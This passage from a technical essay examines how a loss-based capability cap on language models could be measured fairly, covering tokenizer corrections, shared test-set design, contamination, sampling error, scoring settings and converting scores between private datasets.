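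This matters much less for a limit on trained models than 0.88 suggests, because training removes most of the head start. Meister's figures allow a rough check. Two of her byte-pair tokenizers have the same splitting rule and about 128,000 tokens each, but she built one from English alone and the other from the balanced mixture. They average 2.4 and 4.3 bytes per token on web text in the 31 training languages, so the formula gives their untrained models about 6.9 and 4.0 bits per byte. After training, the models scored 1.20 and 1.16 on a different set of texts in the same languages, so the gap shrank from about 3 bits per byte to 0.04.

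Schaeffer and Koyejo also prove that no score can have all three of the properties one might want:

- Only the true distribution of the text gets the best expected score.
- Two systems that give every text the same probability get the same score.
- Untrained models tie, whatever their tokenizers.

Bits per byte has the first two properties. A score that subtracts each tokenizer's untrained baseline has the first and third, but it can give different scores to two systems that make identical predictions. For a cap, the second property matters far more than the third. Developers would have good reason to reject a rule that stopped one company and not another when their models predicted every text equally well. The third property concerns untrained models, which nobody is proposing to regulate.

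A rival correction, unigram-normalized loss, has the same fault. It divides each token's probability by how often that token occurs, and its supporters had reported a correlation of 0.989 with a byte-style score. Schaeffer and Koyejo found that nearly all of this correlation came from mixing models of different sizes, since larger models do better on both measures. After they controlled for size, the correlation was 0.057. Developers would have to agree on one correction in advance, because two reasonable-looking corrections can rank the same models differently.

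### One text, many tokenizations

The standard calculation has a small bias that dividing by bytes does not remove. A tokenizer always splits a given text the same way, but the model could usually produce that text from other sequences of tokens. For example, it could write "range" as a single token, as "ran" followed by "ge", or as "r" followed by "ange". The probability that the model writes "range" is the sum of the probabilities of all such sequences, but the standard calculation counts only the one the tokenizer produces.

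Suppose the model gives a piece of text a probability of 0.400 as a single token, and 0.002 and 0.0005 when the text is split in two other ways. The total is 0.4025, so the true loss is 0.910 nats, while the usual calculation, which counts only the single token, gives 0.916. The other splits can only add probability, so the reported loss is always slightly too high, and the model is slightly closer to a cap than it appears.

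Summing over every tokenization is impossible for a long text. A string of n bytes can be split in up to 2^(n−1) ways, and although the vocabulary rules out most of them, the number left still grows exponentially. In 2021, Cao and Rimell proposed that researchers estimate the sum, which Taylor and McCoy note takes significant extra computation. The usual method is to sample alternative tokenizations, run the model on each, and weight the results according to how likely the sampling was to pick them. With 100 samples, the test takes about 100 times as much computation as scoring a single tokenization. Tim Vieira and colleagues have since developed algorithms that convert a model's token probabilities into character probabilities by tracking the most probable token sequences that match the text so far.

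The correction for alternative tokenizations is usually tiny, because models learn almost entirely from standard tokenizations and give the others very little probability. *Should You Marginalize over Possible Tokenizations?* (Chirkova et al., 2023) estimated the correction for several models and found a difference of no more than 0.5% in most cases, with larger ones for text containing long, complex words. Code is full of long compound names, so its correction may be above average. But a comparison between two developers is affected only by the difference between their corrections, which should be smaller than either one. A spot check on a sample of files would probably be enough.

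### Bytes, spaces and special tokens

Mistakes in handling the text can distort scores more. Three of Meister's tokenizers, built only from English text, could not represent 32 of the 256 byte values, and none had a token containing an opening curly brace. They silently deleted those characters, so their models were never scored on them. One of these models got 0.371 bits per byte on code. When Meister retrained it with the missing bytes restored, the score rose to 0.399. The defect had lowered the score by 7%, as much as the full range of scores among the tokenizers without it, and had put the faulty models at the top of the ranking. A tester can catch this by converting the tokens back into text and comparing the result with the original.

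Even a tokenizer with no missing bytes may alter the text before splitting it. An accented letter can be stored as one character (two bytes) or as a plain letter plus an accent (three bytes), and some tokenizers convert one form into the other. Meister divides by the length of the original file, so the conversion cannot change the denominator.

Long files cause a similar problem. If a model can read only the first 6,000 bytes of a 10,000-byte file, dividing its total loss by 10,000 makes the score 40% too low. Meister counts only the part of the file that the model was scored on. Developers also set a model's context limit in tokens, which gives models with coarse tokenizers an advantage. A limit of 2,048 tokens holds about 8,200 bytes at 4 bytes per token but only 6,300 at 3.08, so the model with the finer tokenizer has less preceding text to base its predictions on. Setting the limit in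 bytes would remove that advantage.

Special tokens are markers that a developer adds to the text, such as at the start or end of a document. Meister's models always received a start marker in training, and *Tokenizer ablations* warns users to add it by hand, since the models were never trained on input without it. An end marker adds to the loss but not to the file's byte count. If the loss on the marker is 3 nats, including it raises the total loss by 1.2% on the 1,000-byte file and by 0.12% on a file ten times as long. An AI company's code probably also contains these markers written out as ordinary text, which a scoring program has to treat as text.

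Even after dividing by bytes, scores on code in particular depend on whitespace. The division cancels the difference between a tokenizer that turns eight spaces of indentation into one token and another that turns them into several. But predictable spaces add little to the loss, and each still counts as a byte. If replacing spaces with tabs shortened the 1,000-byte file to 850 bytes and left the total loss at 250 nats, the score would rise from 0.36 to 0.42 bits per byte for the same program. This doesn't matter when every developer scores the same file, but when each scores its own codebase, formatting habits affect the result. Converting OpenAI's and Anthropic's existing scores to bits per byte would therefore still not make them comparable.

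### How large is the remaining error?

The table below restates the main effects at a loss of 0.73, close to the loss of OpenAI's best internal model. The last column compares each effect with the 2026 pace of OpenAI's released models, which METR put at about 0.156 nats a year.

| Effect | Share of loss | Nats per token | Equivalent progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction, extreme tokenizers on Python | 36% | 0.26 | 20 months |
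| No correction, Mixtral and Llama 3 on WikiText-2 | 14% | 0.10 | 8 months |
| Deleted bytes | 7% | 0.05 | 4 months |
| Claude-style and GPT-4o-style splitting rules, after correction | 0 to 2% | up to 0.017 | up to 6 weeks |
| Counting only the standard tokenization | usually under 0.5% | under 0.004 | under 9 days |

Without a correction, a common limit would be useless, since the choice of tokenizer could matter more than a year of research. Correcting the scores and checking for deleted text would leave only the effects in the last two rows, which together come to perhaps 0.02 nats. That is as wide as the 0.68 to 0.70 range in which Pachocki expects new capabilities, so a limit could not reliably separate 0.69 from 0.70 across companies. But any limit needs a margin for surprises, and a sensible one would be wider than 0.02 nats. For comparison, OpenAI's best internal model is already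 0.029 nats below GPT-6.2 Astra. A margin of about 5%, or 0.04 nats, would cover the tokenizer's remaining effect, provided that every developer scores the same text and that the small-model results hold for much larger models.

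## What would a shared test have to contain, and how should it be scored?

The leading developers do not yet share a test. Whoever builds one has to choose which kinds of writing to include, keep the test out of everyone's training data, and make it large enough that no developer appears to have reached the limit just because of a lucky choice of files. Developers also have to run the test the same way, because settings they rarely publish with their scores can change those scores by more than a year of research does.

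### Code, prose, mathematics or many languages

OpenAI and Anthropic both chose code, which has several advantages. Software companies hold large amounts of unpublished code, and predicting code often requires working out what a program does. AI research also consists largely of writing code, so skill at coding matters to anyone worried about AI speeding up its own development. The drawback is that a developer can lower its loss on code just by training on more of it.

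Prose covers far more subjects, but writers have more freedom in how they phrase things, so more of the loss is probably impossible for any model to eliminate. The loss also depends on the kind of prose. *Nacrith* (2026) describes a file compressor, built on a small open language model, that needed 0.723 bits per byte for a UK government technical report and 0.918, or 27% more, for a nineteenth-century children's book. The report came out a year after the model, so the model could not have memorized it.

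Many tokens in mathematical text, such as the result of a calculation, follow from what came before, so predicting them depends less on knowing an author's habits. But there is much less mathematics than prose, and most of it is already on the public web. Including languages other than English would bring back the tokenizer problems, which are worst in those languages. If the test left them out, though, a developer that trained mainly on Chinese would look weaker than it is, and could go further than the others before a cap stopped it.

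A shared test could contain a mixture of text, but a single average over that mixture can hide large differences. *Paloma* (Bhagia, Hofmann and colleagues, 2023) is a benchmark designed to expose them. It measures how well models predict text from hundreds of separate domains, such as one newspaper's website, one Reddit forum or one programming language. The first version had 585 domains from 18 sources, and the final version has 546 from 16.

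The team trained six models, each with a billion parameters, on popular public collections of text. Three were trained only on pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. These three predicted some other sources poorly, including the set of 100 programming languages, and their perplexity on some sources did not fall steadily during training. Larger models did better in almost every domain, but by unequal amounts, and they did worse on some individual words.

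So under a cap, the weight given to each domain can decide who has to stop. The invented example below uses scores in bits per byte, where lower is better.

| | Code | Prose | Average, half code | Average, 80% code | Average, 20% code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.36 | 0.54 |
| Model B | 0.36 | 0.54 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.50 |

The models tie when code and prose count equally. With 80% code, a limit of 0.38 would stop model A's developer but not model B's. With 20% code, a limit of 0.52 would do the reverse.

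More recent evidence suggests that the mixture matters less than this example might imply. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov scored the base models of 19 open reasoning models on mixtures of web text, code, and miscellaneous material, each made from three datasets. Scores on the three mixtures correlated strongly, though scores on individual datasets did not always. Ivanov concludes that it probably doesn't matter much that OpenAI tests only on code, even though recent models have been trained on more code.

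That is more reassuring about broad trends than about a limit. The 19 models ranged from 8 billion to a trillion parameters, and over that range almost any sensible test will rank most of the large models above the small ones. Two leading models whose losses differ by a few hundredths of a nat could still change order when the mixture changes. A shared test should therefore use several datasets for each kind of text, as Ivanov did, and report a score for each kind as well as the average. *Uncheatable Eval* already covers 14 categories of text.

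### When the training data overlaps with the test

Even a little contamination can change a score. Suppose a model's loss is 0.75 nats per token on new text and 0.05 on passages it has memorized. If 1% of the test tokens come from memorized passages, the overall loss falls by 0.007, which equals about 16 days of progress at the pace Cotra and Denain found for OpenAI's released models in 2026. If 5% do, it falls by 0.035, or about 12 weeks of progress.

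Removing test documents from the training data is not enough, because a test passage can also appear inside a longer, unrelated document. Bhagia and colleagues therefore ask developers to remove overlapping passages, and they label results from developers who have not. Earlier benchmarks were less strict. The Pile, a widely used collection of text, removed duplicate documents from only two of its 22 parts before setting test data aside.

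Contamination improves a developer's score on an ordinary benchmark, but under a cap it brings the developer closer to the limit. Developers would therefore have a reason to keep the test text out of their training data, although they cannot filter out text they have never seen.

Training data can also resemble the test without containing any of it. Kim, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data*, measured this resemblance using word frequencies alone. Their measure is the average number of bits needed to encode the test's words with a code designed for the training data's word frequencies:

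UCE = −Σ Q(w) log₂ P(w)

Q(w) is how often the word w occurs in the test, and P(w) is how often it occurs in the training data. A lower value means that the test and the training data use words more similarly. The researchers trained models of up to 3.36 billion parameters on four collections of web text and tested them on ten benchmarks. On every benchmark, the collections whose word use was closer to the benchmark's produced more accurate models. No collection was best on all ten, as one made of educational pages led on science questions and an older, more general one led on two tests of common sense.

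In a second experiment, the researchers chose training documents whose words matched seven target benchmarks, while keeping the amount of training fixed at 70 billion tokens. With one of the two collections they filtered, accuracy on those seven benchmarks rose almost perfectly linearly, by about 14 percentage points for each one-bit drop in the measure. Accuracy on four other benchmarks showed no such trend, so the models had improved on the targets but not in general.

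Kim and colleagues measured accuracy on benchmarks, not loss on running text. But most of those benchmarks score a model by the probabilities it gives to candidate answers, so loss probably responds similarly. If so, a developer whose training data resembles the test will get a lower loss than its model's general ability warrants, and a search for copied passages won't reveal this. A varied test reduces the problem, since no training collection can closely resemble all of it.

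### Public, private or new text

Public text is the easiest kind to share, but also the hardest to keep out of training data. *Byte Language Models* (2026) uses the held-out set for OLMo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. The set contains 18,523 documents, including books, web pages, academic papers, Reddit posts, code and Wikipedia articles, and part of it is WikiText-103, which dates from 2016. This set works for a developer that publishes its training data, because outsiders can search that data for overlaps. They cannot do this for a closed model, whose training data may include some of the many copies of such well-known text on the web.

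Private text avoids this, but somebody has to hold it. Computing a score requires both the model and the text. Unless cryptography or sealed hardware keeps each hidden from the other party, either the developer must give its model to the holder or the holder must give the text to the developer. A developer that receives the text could keep a copy.

OpenAI or Anthropic could offer its own code as the common test, but its models would probably predict that code better than an equally capable rival's would. Even if the developer had kept the test files out of training, its models might have learned the company's naming habits and internal libraries from other files. Under a cap, the better score would hurt the developer, because it would reach the limit sooner. Private code from companies that do not train language models, such as a bank or a games studio, would be a fairer test.

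The test could also use text that did not exist when the models were trained. *Uncheatable Eval* collects newly published text for this purpose, and all of Ivanov's test data is from after the models' knowledge cutoffs. This would also suit a cap, because if a developer fixes its training data before a long training run, a tester can gather new text during the run.

New text also has weaknesses as test material. Outsiders usually have to rely on the developer's statement of the cutoff date. Newly published pages often contain old material, such as quotations, software licences and copied code. A model with a later cutoff has an advantage because its training data covers more recent events and software versions. And once a developer trains a model on data that includes a batch, that batch is no longer unseen text for that model.

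The most serious difficulty is that AI systems are writing more and more of the new text and code. Suppose model A writes a text by choosing each token at random according to its own probabilities. Its expected loss on that text is its own entropy, H(A), a measure of how uncertain it is on average. Any other model B has an expected loss of

H(A) + D(A‖B)

The second term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far B's probabilities are from A's. It is never negative, so on average no model can predict A's writing better than A does, even one that is much better at predicting human writing.

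Real cases are less clear-cut because the test measures base models, while the text is written by post-trained assistants and then edited by people. But a base model probably still has some advantage on text from assistants built on it or on its relatives. Suppose one developer's assistants wrote 40% of the test code, and its base model's loss on that part is 0.05 nats lower than an equally good rival's. Its overall loss would then be 0.02 nats lower, which is the entire width of Pachocki's 0.68 to 0.70 range.

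If AI-written text is easier to predict than human writing, every model's loss will fall as the share of AI-written text in the test grows, and this will look like progress. A tester can check for this by running the same old model on each new batch of test text. That model's weights never change, so if its loss falls from one batch to the next, the text has become easier to predict.

Unpublished material from before about 2022 would avoid most of this problem, because people wrote nearly all of it and models have not been trained on it. Archives are still digitizing old letters and records, and many companies have old code that never left their servers. But the supply of such material is limited, and old code uses outdated libraries. A sensible test might combine this material with a smaller amount of new text and report the two scores separately. If a developer's model did unusually well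 only on the new text, the tester could look into who or what wrote that text.

### How much text is enough?

A test score is an average over a sample of text, and a different sample would give a slightly different score. The standard error measures how much the score typically varies for this reason:

standard error = s × √(D / N)

Here s is the standard deviation of the per-token loss, N is the number of tokens, and D is the design effect, which accounts for dependence between tokens. The inputs in this section are illustrative.

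Suppose s is 2 nats. This is larger than the average loss of about 0.7 because most tokens have a loss near zero and a few have a very high loss. If the tokens were independent, D would be 1 and a million tokens would give a standard error of 0.002 nats.

Tokens from the same file are not independent. A file full of unusual names is hard to predict throughout, while a file of routine settings is easy throughout. The design effect for such clusters is

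D = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where m is the number of tokens scored in each file and ρ is the correlation between the losses of two tokens from the same file. With 1,200 tokens per file and a correlation of only 0.02, D is 25 and the standard error rises to 0.01. That is half the width of the 0.68 to 0.70 range. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors either way, so a measured loss of 0.69 would be compatible with anything from 0.67 to 0.71.

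Adding files reduces the error much faster than adding tokens from the same files. The table uses the same assumptions and varies only the test design.

| Files | Tokens scored per file | Total tokens | Design effect | Standard error (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 8,192 | 2.1 million | 165 | 0.018 |
| 833 | 1,200 | 1 million | 25 | 0.010 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 1 million | 3 | 0.003 |
| 20,833 | 1,200 | 25 million | 25 | 0.002 |

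The first row roughly matches the default limits in Marin's scoring tool, 256 documents per dataset and 32 kilobytes per document. Those limits work for finding a model's weak spots but would be too loose to serve as a cap. The tool can also score just part of a document while the model reads the rest as context. A tester could use this for the design in the third row, scoring 100 tokens from deep inside each of 10,000 files.

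Paloma sets a minimum of about 100,000 tokens for most of its domains, based on measurements of how much scores varied between samples. Under the assumptions above, the standard error would be about 0.03 nats for a domain of that size and about 0.001 nats for all 71 million tokens in the test half of the first version. Scores for single domains are therefore useful for diagnosis but too noisy to serve as limits.

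Files can form clusters too. All the code in one company's repository shares conventions and authors, so testing on more of it gives little information about how a model would do on another company's code. OpenAI's held-out set is small and comes from a single company, and a larger sample from that company would fix only the size.

### Scoring two models on the same text

Comparing two models is easier than measuring either one, because a difficult file raises both losses and most of the effect cancels in the difference. If each score has a standard error of e, and r is the correlation between the errors the two models would show across different samples, then

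standard error of the difference = e × √(2(1 − r))

If two models' scores each have a standard error of 0.01 and come from separate samples, the scores are uncorrelated and their difference has a standard error of 0.014. If both models are scored on the same sample and their scores have a correlation of 0.95, the standard error of the difference falls to 0.003. Getting the same precision from separate samples would take 20 times as much text.

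It may be better to set the limit relative to a named reference model than at a fixed loss of 0.70. Developers could agree not to train a model that beats the reference by more than a certain amount on the shared text. The reference could be an open-weight model, which anyone can run. An unusually easy sample would lower both models' losses, so much of the error would cancel.

If the shared text never changed, developers could also define the limit as a loss on exactly that text. Sampling error would then not affect whether a model had crossed the limit, because every developer would average over the same tokens. It would still affect how accurately the score reflected the model's ability on other text, and replacing the shared text would make it uncertain again whether a model had crossed the limit.

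### Context, overlap and document boundaries

A model predicts better when it has more preceding text. Suppose its loss averages 1.10 nats on the first 500 tokens of any input and 0.70 on the rest. (Real losses fall more gradually.) The table shows three ways of feeding it the same 10,000-token file.

| Method | Loss | Inputs to process |
|---|---|---|
| The whole file as one input | 0.72 | 1 |
| Separate pieces of 1,000 tokens | 0.90 | 10 |
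| Overlapping pieces of 1,000 tokens, each starting 500 after the last | 0.72 | 19 |

Cutting the file into separate pieces raises the loss by 0.18, because the model has to start ten times with no earlier text to draw on. That is about as large as the gap between GPT-4 and OpenAI's best internal model. The tester can avoid this by overlapping the pieces and scoring all of the first piece but only the second half of each later one, so that nearly every scored token has at least 500 tokens before it. This takes about twice as much computation.

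Published tests differ on these settings. Bhagia and colleagues cut long documents into non-overlapping pieces. Marin's tool has a default maximum of 4,096 tokens. *Information Capacity* (2025) uses a multilingual mixture of books, web pages, code and papers, but cuts every sample to 1,024 tokens, so it measures prediction only over short distances. Any of these choices allows a fair ranking if everyone follows it and the length is set in bytes.

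A test used for a cap should use a long context, because a test that leaves out the rest of a project won't measure some of what a leading model can do. The tester could report one score at a context length that every developer's model can handle and a second at a much longer length.

The rules also have to define where one document ends and the next begins. If a tester joins several files into a single input, the model can use earlier files to predict later ones. Suppose every 1,000-token file opens with the same 50-token company notice, and the model's loss on the notice is 1 nat per token the first time it appears in an input and almost zero after that. The notice adds 0.05 nats to the average loss if the tester scores each file alone, but only about 0.005 if the tester joins ten files. Scoring each document separately, as Paloma does, removes this effect. Removing repeated notices from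 the test text would also help.

Marin warns that base models are sensitive to labels such as "User:" and "Assistant:", and recommends neutral formats. The safest rule is to give the model only the document's text and the start marker it saw in training.

### Numerical precision and outside help

Ordinary rounding in a model's calculations has little effect on the loss. Many models compute in bfloat16, a 16-bit format in which neighbouring values between 16 and 32 are 0.125 apart, so rounding can shift a token's raw score in that range by up to 0.0625. Over a million tokens, these shifts nearly all cancel out.

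Float16, another 16-bit format, cannot store a positive number much below 0.00000006. If the software rounds a smaller probability to zero, the loss becomes infinite. If it replaces the zero with a minimum value, the loss no longer reflects how bad the prediction was. Computing the logarithms directly in 32-bit precision avoids both errors.

Developers also make compressed versions of their models, with weights rounded to eight or even four bits, to run them more cheaply. This rounding usually raises the loss somewhat. The rules should require testing the most precise version the developer has, since a cap is meant to limit the best model.

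Precision matters far more if the tester compresses the text instead of calculating the loss. An arithmetic coder with 16-bit precision can divide its interval into only 65,536 slices. If the model has a vocabulary of about 49,000 tokens and each must get at least one slice, three quarters of the slices are used up before the coder takes the model's predictions into account. This can add as many as two bits per token. *Nacrith* reports that raising the precision to 24 bits, with the same language model, reduced the compressed size of a one-megabyte sample of Wikipedia from 1.817 to 1.300 bits per byte.

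The same paper compared its full system with FineZip, another compressor that used the same language model. *Nacrith* compressed the government report to 30,171 bytes and FineZip to 40,747. Part of the difference came from precision, and part from extra components, including one that adapts to the text during compression. A shared test should rule out such components and keep the weights frozen, so that developers compare their models rather than their compression software.

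### Replacing the text without breaking the series

Any test set will need replacing eventually. Private text may leak, new text becomes dated, and code becomes less relevant as the libraries it uses go out of date. If developers simply switched to another set, nobody could tell whether a change in scores came from the models or the text.

The remedy is to score the same models on both sets before retiring the old one. Suppose three models have losses of 0.80, 0.76 and 0.73 on the old set, and 0.62, 0.59 and 0.5675 on the new one. These points lie on a straight line:

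new loss = 0.02 + 0.75 × old loss

A limit of 0.70 on the old set therefore becomes 0.545 on the new one. No model has reached the limit yet, so converting it means extending the line 0.03 beyond the best model. If the true slope there were 0.65 instead of 0.75, the new limit would be wrong by 0.003. The error would be larger if the best model were far from the limit, so it helps to include the newest models in the comparison.

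Small errors also build up over repeated replacements. If each replacement adds an independent error of 0.003, ten replacements produce a typical error of about 0.01. Replacing a quarter of the text at a time would make the transition smoother, because old and new models could still be compared directly on the other three quarters.

Developers would have to keep their old models runnable for this. OpenAI seems able to do so. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) reports that the company gives GPT-3.5's loss on its "current main evaluation dataset". This wording suggests that the main dataset can change and that OpenAI can score old models on a new one.

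To help detect whether the test text has leaked, the tester could keep a sealed reserve of files from the same sources and rarely use it. If a new model did much better on the main set than on the reserve, and older models did not, the new model had probably seen the main set in training. After retiring a set, the tester could publish it so that outsiders could rerun the test on open models and check the earlier results.

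### Could a third party build it?

Larsen and colleagues, writing for the AI forecasting group AI Futures Project, think a reasonable third party could "pretty easily" make a shared dataset for all the leading companies. They are probably right about a first version. Ivanov assembled nine datasets and scored 19 base models, leaving out DeepSeek V4 Pro because it did not fit on the available machine, and Marin's scoring software is already public.

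Running the test would also take little compute. Scoring a token takes about two arithmetic operations per active parameter, so a model with a trillion active parameters would need about 5 × 10¹⁹ operations to score 25 million tokens. A training run of 10²⁶ operations is two million times larger.

Copyright is a bigger obstacle. Ivanov published the code that collects the test text but not the text itself, and warned that running the code again might not produce identical data. A shared test can't work that way because everyone has to score exactly the same bytes, so the third party would need licences from the copyright owners. Private code from companies outside the AI industry looks even better here, since one contract could cover both the right to use it and a promise not to publish it.

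After the first version, somebody would have to keep finding new text, estimating how much of it AI systems had written, and linking each new set to the previous one. The third party would also need the developers' cooperation to score closed base models, whereas Ivanov did not need permission to score open ones.

Choosing how much each kind of text counts may be the hardest part, because it has no purely technical answer. A developer whose models are strongest in code would reach the limit later if code counted for less, so it would want that, while its rivals would want code to count for more. The third party should therefore set the weights before any developer sees its scores.

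## Can scores on private datasets be converted into one another?

If developers cannot agree on a shared test, each will keep scoring its models on its own code. They could then set a separate limit for each company, or try to work out from a model's score on one company's code what it would have scored on another's.

### A separate limit for each developer

A separate limit for each company, as in Kaplan's reading of Pachocki's proposal, is much easier to adopt than a common one. A company picks a fixed sample of its own code, records its best model's score and sets its limit somewhat below that. The code never leaves the company, and the tokenizer doesn't matter as long as it stays the same. A company can also start without waiting for the others.

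Outsiders could not tell whether two such limits were equally strict, even if both companies promised the same percentage, because the floor on each company's code is unknown and the companies start from different losses. Suppose that on some common scale, which nobody has measured, company A's best model has a loss of 0.50 and company B's has 0.55. If both promise to reduce their loss by no more than 5%, A must stop at 0.475 and B at about 0.52, so B has to stop before it reaches A's current loss. B might suspect this but could not use the private scores to check.

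Computing power may be a better unit than a percentage. Each company could plot its loss against training compute for one fixed training method, then promise not to build a model better than that method would produce with, say, four times the compute. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) notes that every dataset has its own scaling slope and loss floor. The company's curve includes both, so "four times the compute" means roughly the same thing on an easy codebase as on a hard one. Setting the limit also requires only a short extrapolation from models the company has trained. But this unit still measures only the distance from a company's own starting point, so B would have the same complaint.

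### Open models as a common yardstick

Companies cannot share their private code, but each could download the same open-weight models, score them on its own code and publish the results, which would reveal almost nothing about the code. They could use Marin's scoring tool. Its documentation advises fixing the exact version of a downloaded dataset when a comparison has to last, and the same precaution would apply to the models.

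Testing even one open model on both companies' code would be informative. OpenAI's best published loss is 3.25 times Anthropic's. If the open model's loss were also about 3.25 times as high on OpenAI's code as on Anthropic's, with each company using the units of its own chart, then the differences in code and units would explain the whole gap.

Several open models would give enough points to draw a conversion curve. The scores below are invented and in bits per byte.

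| Model | Company X's code | Company Y's code |
|---|---|---|
| Open model 1 | 0.50 | 0.325 |
| Open model 2 | 0.44 | 0.279 |
| Open model 3 | 0.40 | 0.249 |
| Open model 4 | 0.36 | 0.220 |
| X's best model | 0.28 | unknown |
| Y's best model | unknown | 0.170 |

A straight line fits the four open models to within 0.001:

Y score = 0.75 × X score − 0.05

It converts X's 0.28 into 0.160, so X's model appears to be ahead of Y's. But a slightly bent curve also fits all four, to within 0.002:

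Y score = 0.92 × (X score − 0.20)^1.33 + 0.14

This curve converts 0.28 into 0.172, which puts Y ahead. The two curves' results differ by about 7%, or roughly four months of progress at the 2026 pace of OpenAI's released models. Sampling error in the open models' scores could easily make it impossible to tell which curve is right.

Both companies' best models score better than every open model, so converting their scores requires extrapolation. Within the range of the open models' scores, the line and the curve nearly agree. A closed model that scored 0.42 on X's code would convert to 0.265 on the line and 0.263 on the curve. Reference models could therefore give a fairly good comparison of older closed models, such as GPT-4 and Claude 1, if open models now predict code better than those did. For new models, someone would have to release a stronger reference model. A company could publish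 the weights of a retired base model, but a reference strong enough to remove the extrapolation would be as good as the models the cap is meant to limit.

Real points would also scatter more than these. A company's codebase is closer to a single dataset than to a mixture, and Ivanov's scores agreed less consistently on single datasets.

A company's model may also be familiar with the company's own code, which adds another error to the conversion. The open models were not trained on either codebase, so the curve describes only models without that familiarity. If familiarity lowers X's score by 3%, an equally good outside model would score 0.289 on X's code, which the straight line converts to 0.167 instead of 0.160. That removes most of X's apparent lead. Y's score may need a similar correction, and the open models' scores can't be used to estimate the size of either one.

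### Predicting one loss from another

The bent curve above has a form that researchers have tested on real models. Brandfonbrener, Anand and colleagues (2024), in *Loss-to-Loss Prediction*, call it a shifted power law:

L₁ ≈ K × (L₀ − E₀)^κ + E₁

A loss L₀ on one dataset can be converted into a loss L₁ on another with the formula L₁ = K(L₀ − E₀)^κ + E₁, where E₀ and E₁ are the floors of the two losses. If κ is 1, the relation is a straight line.

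The team trained 528 models with 20 million to 1.7 billion parameters, 88 on each of six datasets that ranged from web pages to pure code. To test the fitted curves, the team trained a 3.3-billion-parameter model on each dataset, using about 20 times as much compute as the largest run in the fit. The curves predicted these models' scores well. Across pairs of datasets, the exponent κ ranged from 0.88 to 1.13 and K from 0.55 to 1.72. Straight lines extrapolated substantially worse, even though a curve with an exponent that close to 1 looks straight over a short range.

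Those ranges come from pairs of models with the same numbers of parameters and training tokens. In each pair, one model trained on the first dataset and the other on the second, and each was tested on the kind of text it had trained on. The curve therefore predicts the score a developer would get by repeating a training run on different data. It cannot convert OpenAI's scores into Anthropic's, because the two companies also use different methods, and Brandfonbrener and colleagues warn that the translation would fail if the architecture or training algorithm changed.

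A limit requires a different conversion, from a model's loss on one text to its loss on another. The shifted power law works there too, but E₁ becomes the lowest loss on the second text that a model could reach by training on the first dataset. This can be well above the lowest loss possible on that text. As models trained on web pages with little or no code got better at predicting web pages, each further improvement helped less with code. Even at the far end of the fitted curves, these models would predict code much worse than models trained on it.

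In one experiment, Brandfonbrener and colleagues tested the method's accuracy using all 88 models trained on one dataset but only eight trained on another. The scaling law translated from the first dataset explained between 98.6% and 99.1% of the variation in loss on the second. A new law fitted to the eight models alone explained between 45.0% and 97.5%.

Predictions for individual large models were less consistent. The team used two versions of its method to predict the 3.3-billion-parameter models' loss on the correct answers to multiple-choice questions. The better version had an average error of 1.2% on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, and 10.2% on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions. At a loss of 0.73, these errors would equal about three weeks and six months of progress, respectively, at OpenAI's 2026 pace. Loss on a large body of code should be less noisy than loss on short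 answers, so the 1.2% error is probably the better guide if the developer has suitable models to fit the curve.

Brandfonbrener and colleagues suspect that their fits fail mainly where they estimated the floor badly. Such errors matter most for the best models, which are closest to the floor. In the example above, X's floor is 0.20. Overestimating it by 0.02 would shrink the distance to the floor by 7% for open model 1, but by 25% for X's best model.

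*Meta-Scaling Laws* (2026) tries to predict the floor on a new dataset from simple statistics, including how often each token and each three-token sequence occurs and how well gzip compresses the text. A company could publish these statistics without releasing any code. The estimators that captured more of the differences between two datasets predicted the floor more accurately. But gzip exploits repetition over short distances and misses structure over long ones. A program may use a function thousands of lines from its definition, so gzip would miss much of what a leading model can predict in code.

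### Why the training data matters most

How a score on one text converts to a score on another depends mainly on the model's training data. In *LLMs on the Line*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) showed this using more than 6,000 checkpoints, which are snapshots of models during and after training. They changed one part of the training at a time and checked whether the curve linking two losses moved.

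The table gives losses for six of their models, each with about 420 million parameters and trained on about 8 billion tokens. Llama is a transformer, the standard design for language models, and Mamba has a very different architecture. FineWeb-Edu consists of educational web pages, and C4 consists of general web pages. The version of the Pile used here excludes the copyrighted parts.

| Training data | FineWeb-Edu loss, Llama | FineWeb-Edu loss, Mamba | Pile loss, Llama | Pile loss, Mamba |
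|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 2.90 | 2.90 | 3.89 | 4.02 |
| C4 | 3.29 | 3.31 | 4.05 | 4.13 |
| The Pile | 3.32 | 3.32 | 2.75 | 2.75 |

The Llama models trained on C4 and on The Pile have almost the same loss on FineWeb-Edu (3.29 and 3.32), but their losses on The Pile differ by 1.30. Someone who knew the FineWeb-Edu scores but not the training data could not convert them into scores on The Pile. The architecture mattered far less, since replacing Llama with Mamba never changed a loss in this table by more than 0.13.

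Changing the tokenizer, model size, context length or optimizer settings also had little effect on the curves. But even removing duplicates from The Pile shifted them slightly. One group of downloaded models did not fit the pattern, possibly because they used the same weights to read tokens and to predict them, so the training data may not be the only thing that shapes the curves.

Results in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) suggest that two developers who reuse their data to different extents might still share a conversion curve, if the data is otherwise similar. Some of the paper's models trained on the same data several times, and others also trained on paraphrases of it. All of them fell on one curve linking loss on held-out text to loss on benchmark questions.

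The proportions of the mixture matter more. In *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, Marosi and Antal (2026) trained chess models with only part of the training signal for one skill, responding to check. The models still read these moves, but the training algorithm ignored a chosen share of them when adjusting the weights. Marosi and Antal then compared models with equal loss on everything else.

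Models that kept 10% of the signal reached a given level of skill late. Their loss on everything else had to fall 0.29 to 0.49 nats further than that of fully trained models. This delay hardly changed between 9.7 million and 3 billion parameters. The effect of keeping a fraction f of the signal also followed a simple rule:

odds(f) = f × odds(1) + (1 − f) × odds(0)

The odds here are the odds that a model gives a legal reply to check, and the models compared have the same general loss. Suppose that in some position a fully trained model gives legal replies a probability of 90% (odds of 9), and a model that received none of the signal gives them 20% (odds of 0.25). A model that kept 30% of the signal would have odds of 0.3 × 9 + 0.7 × 0.25, or about 2.9, a probability of 74%.

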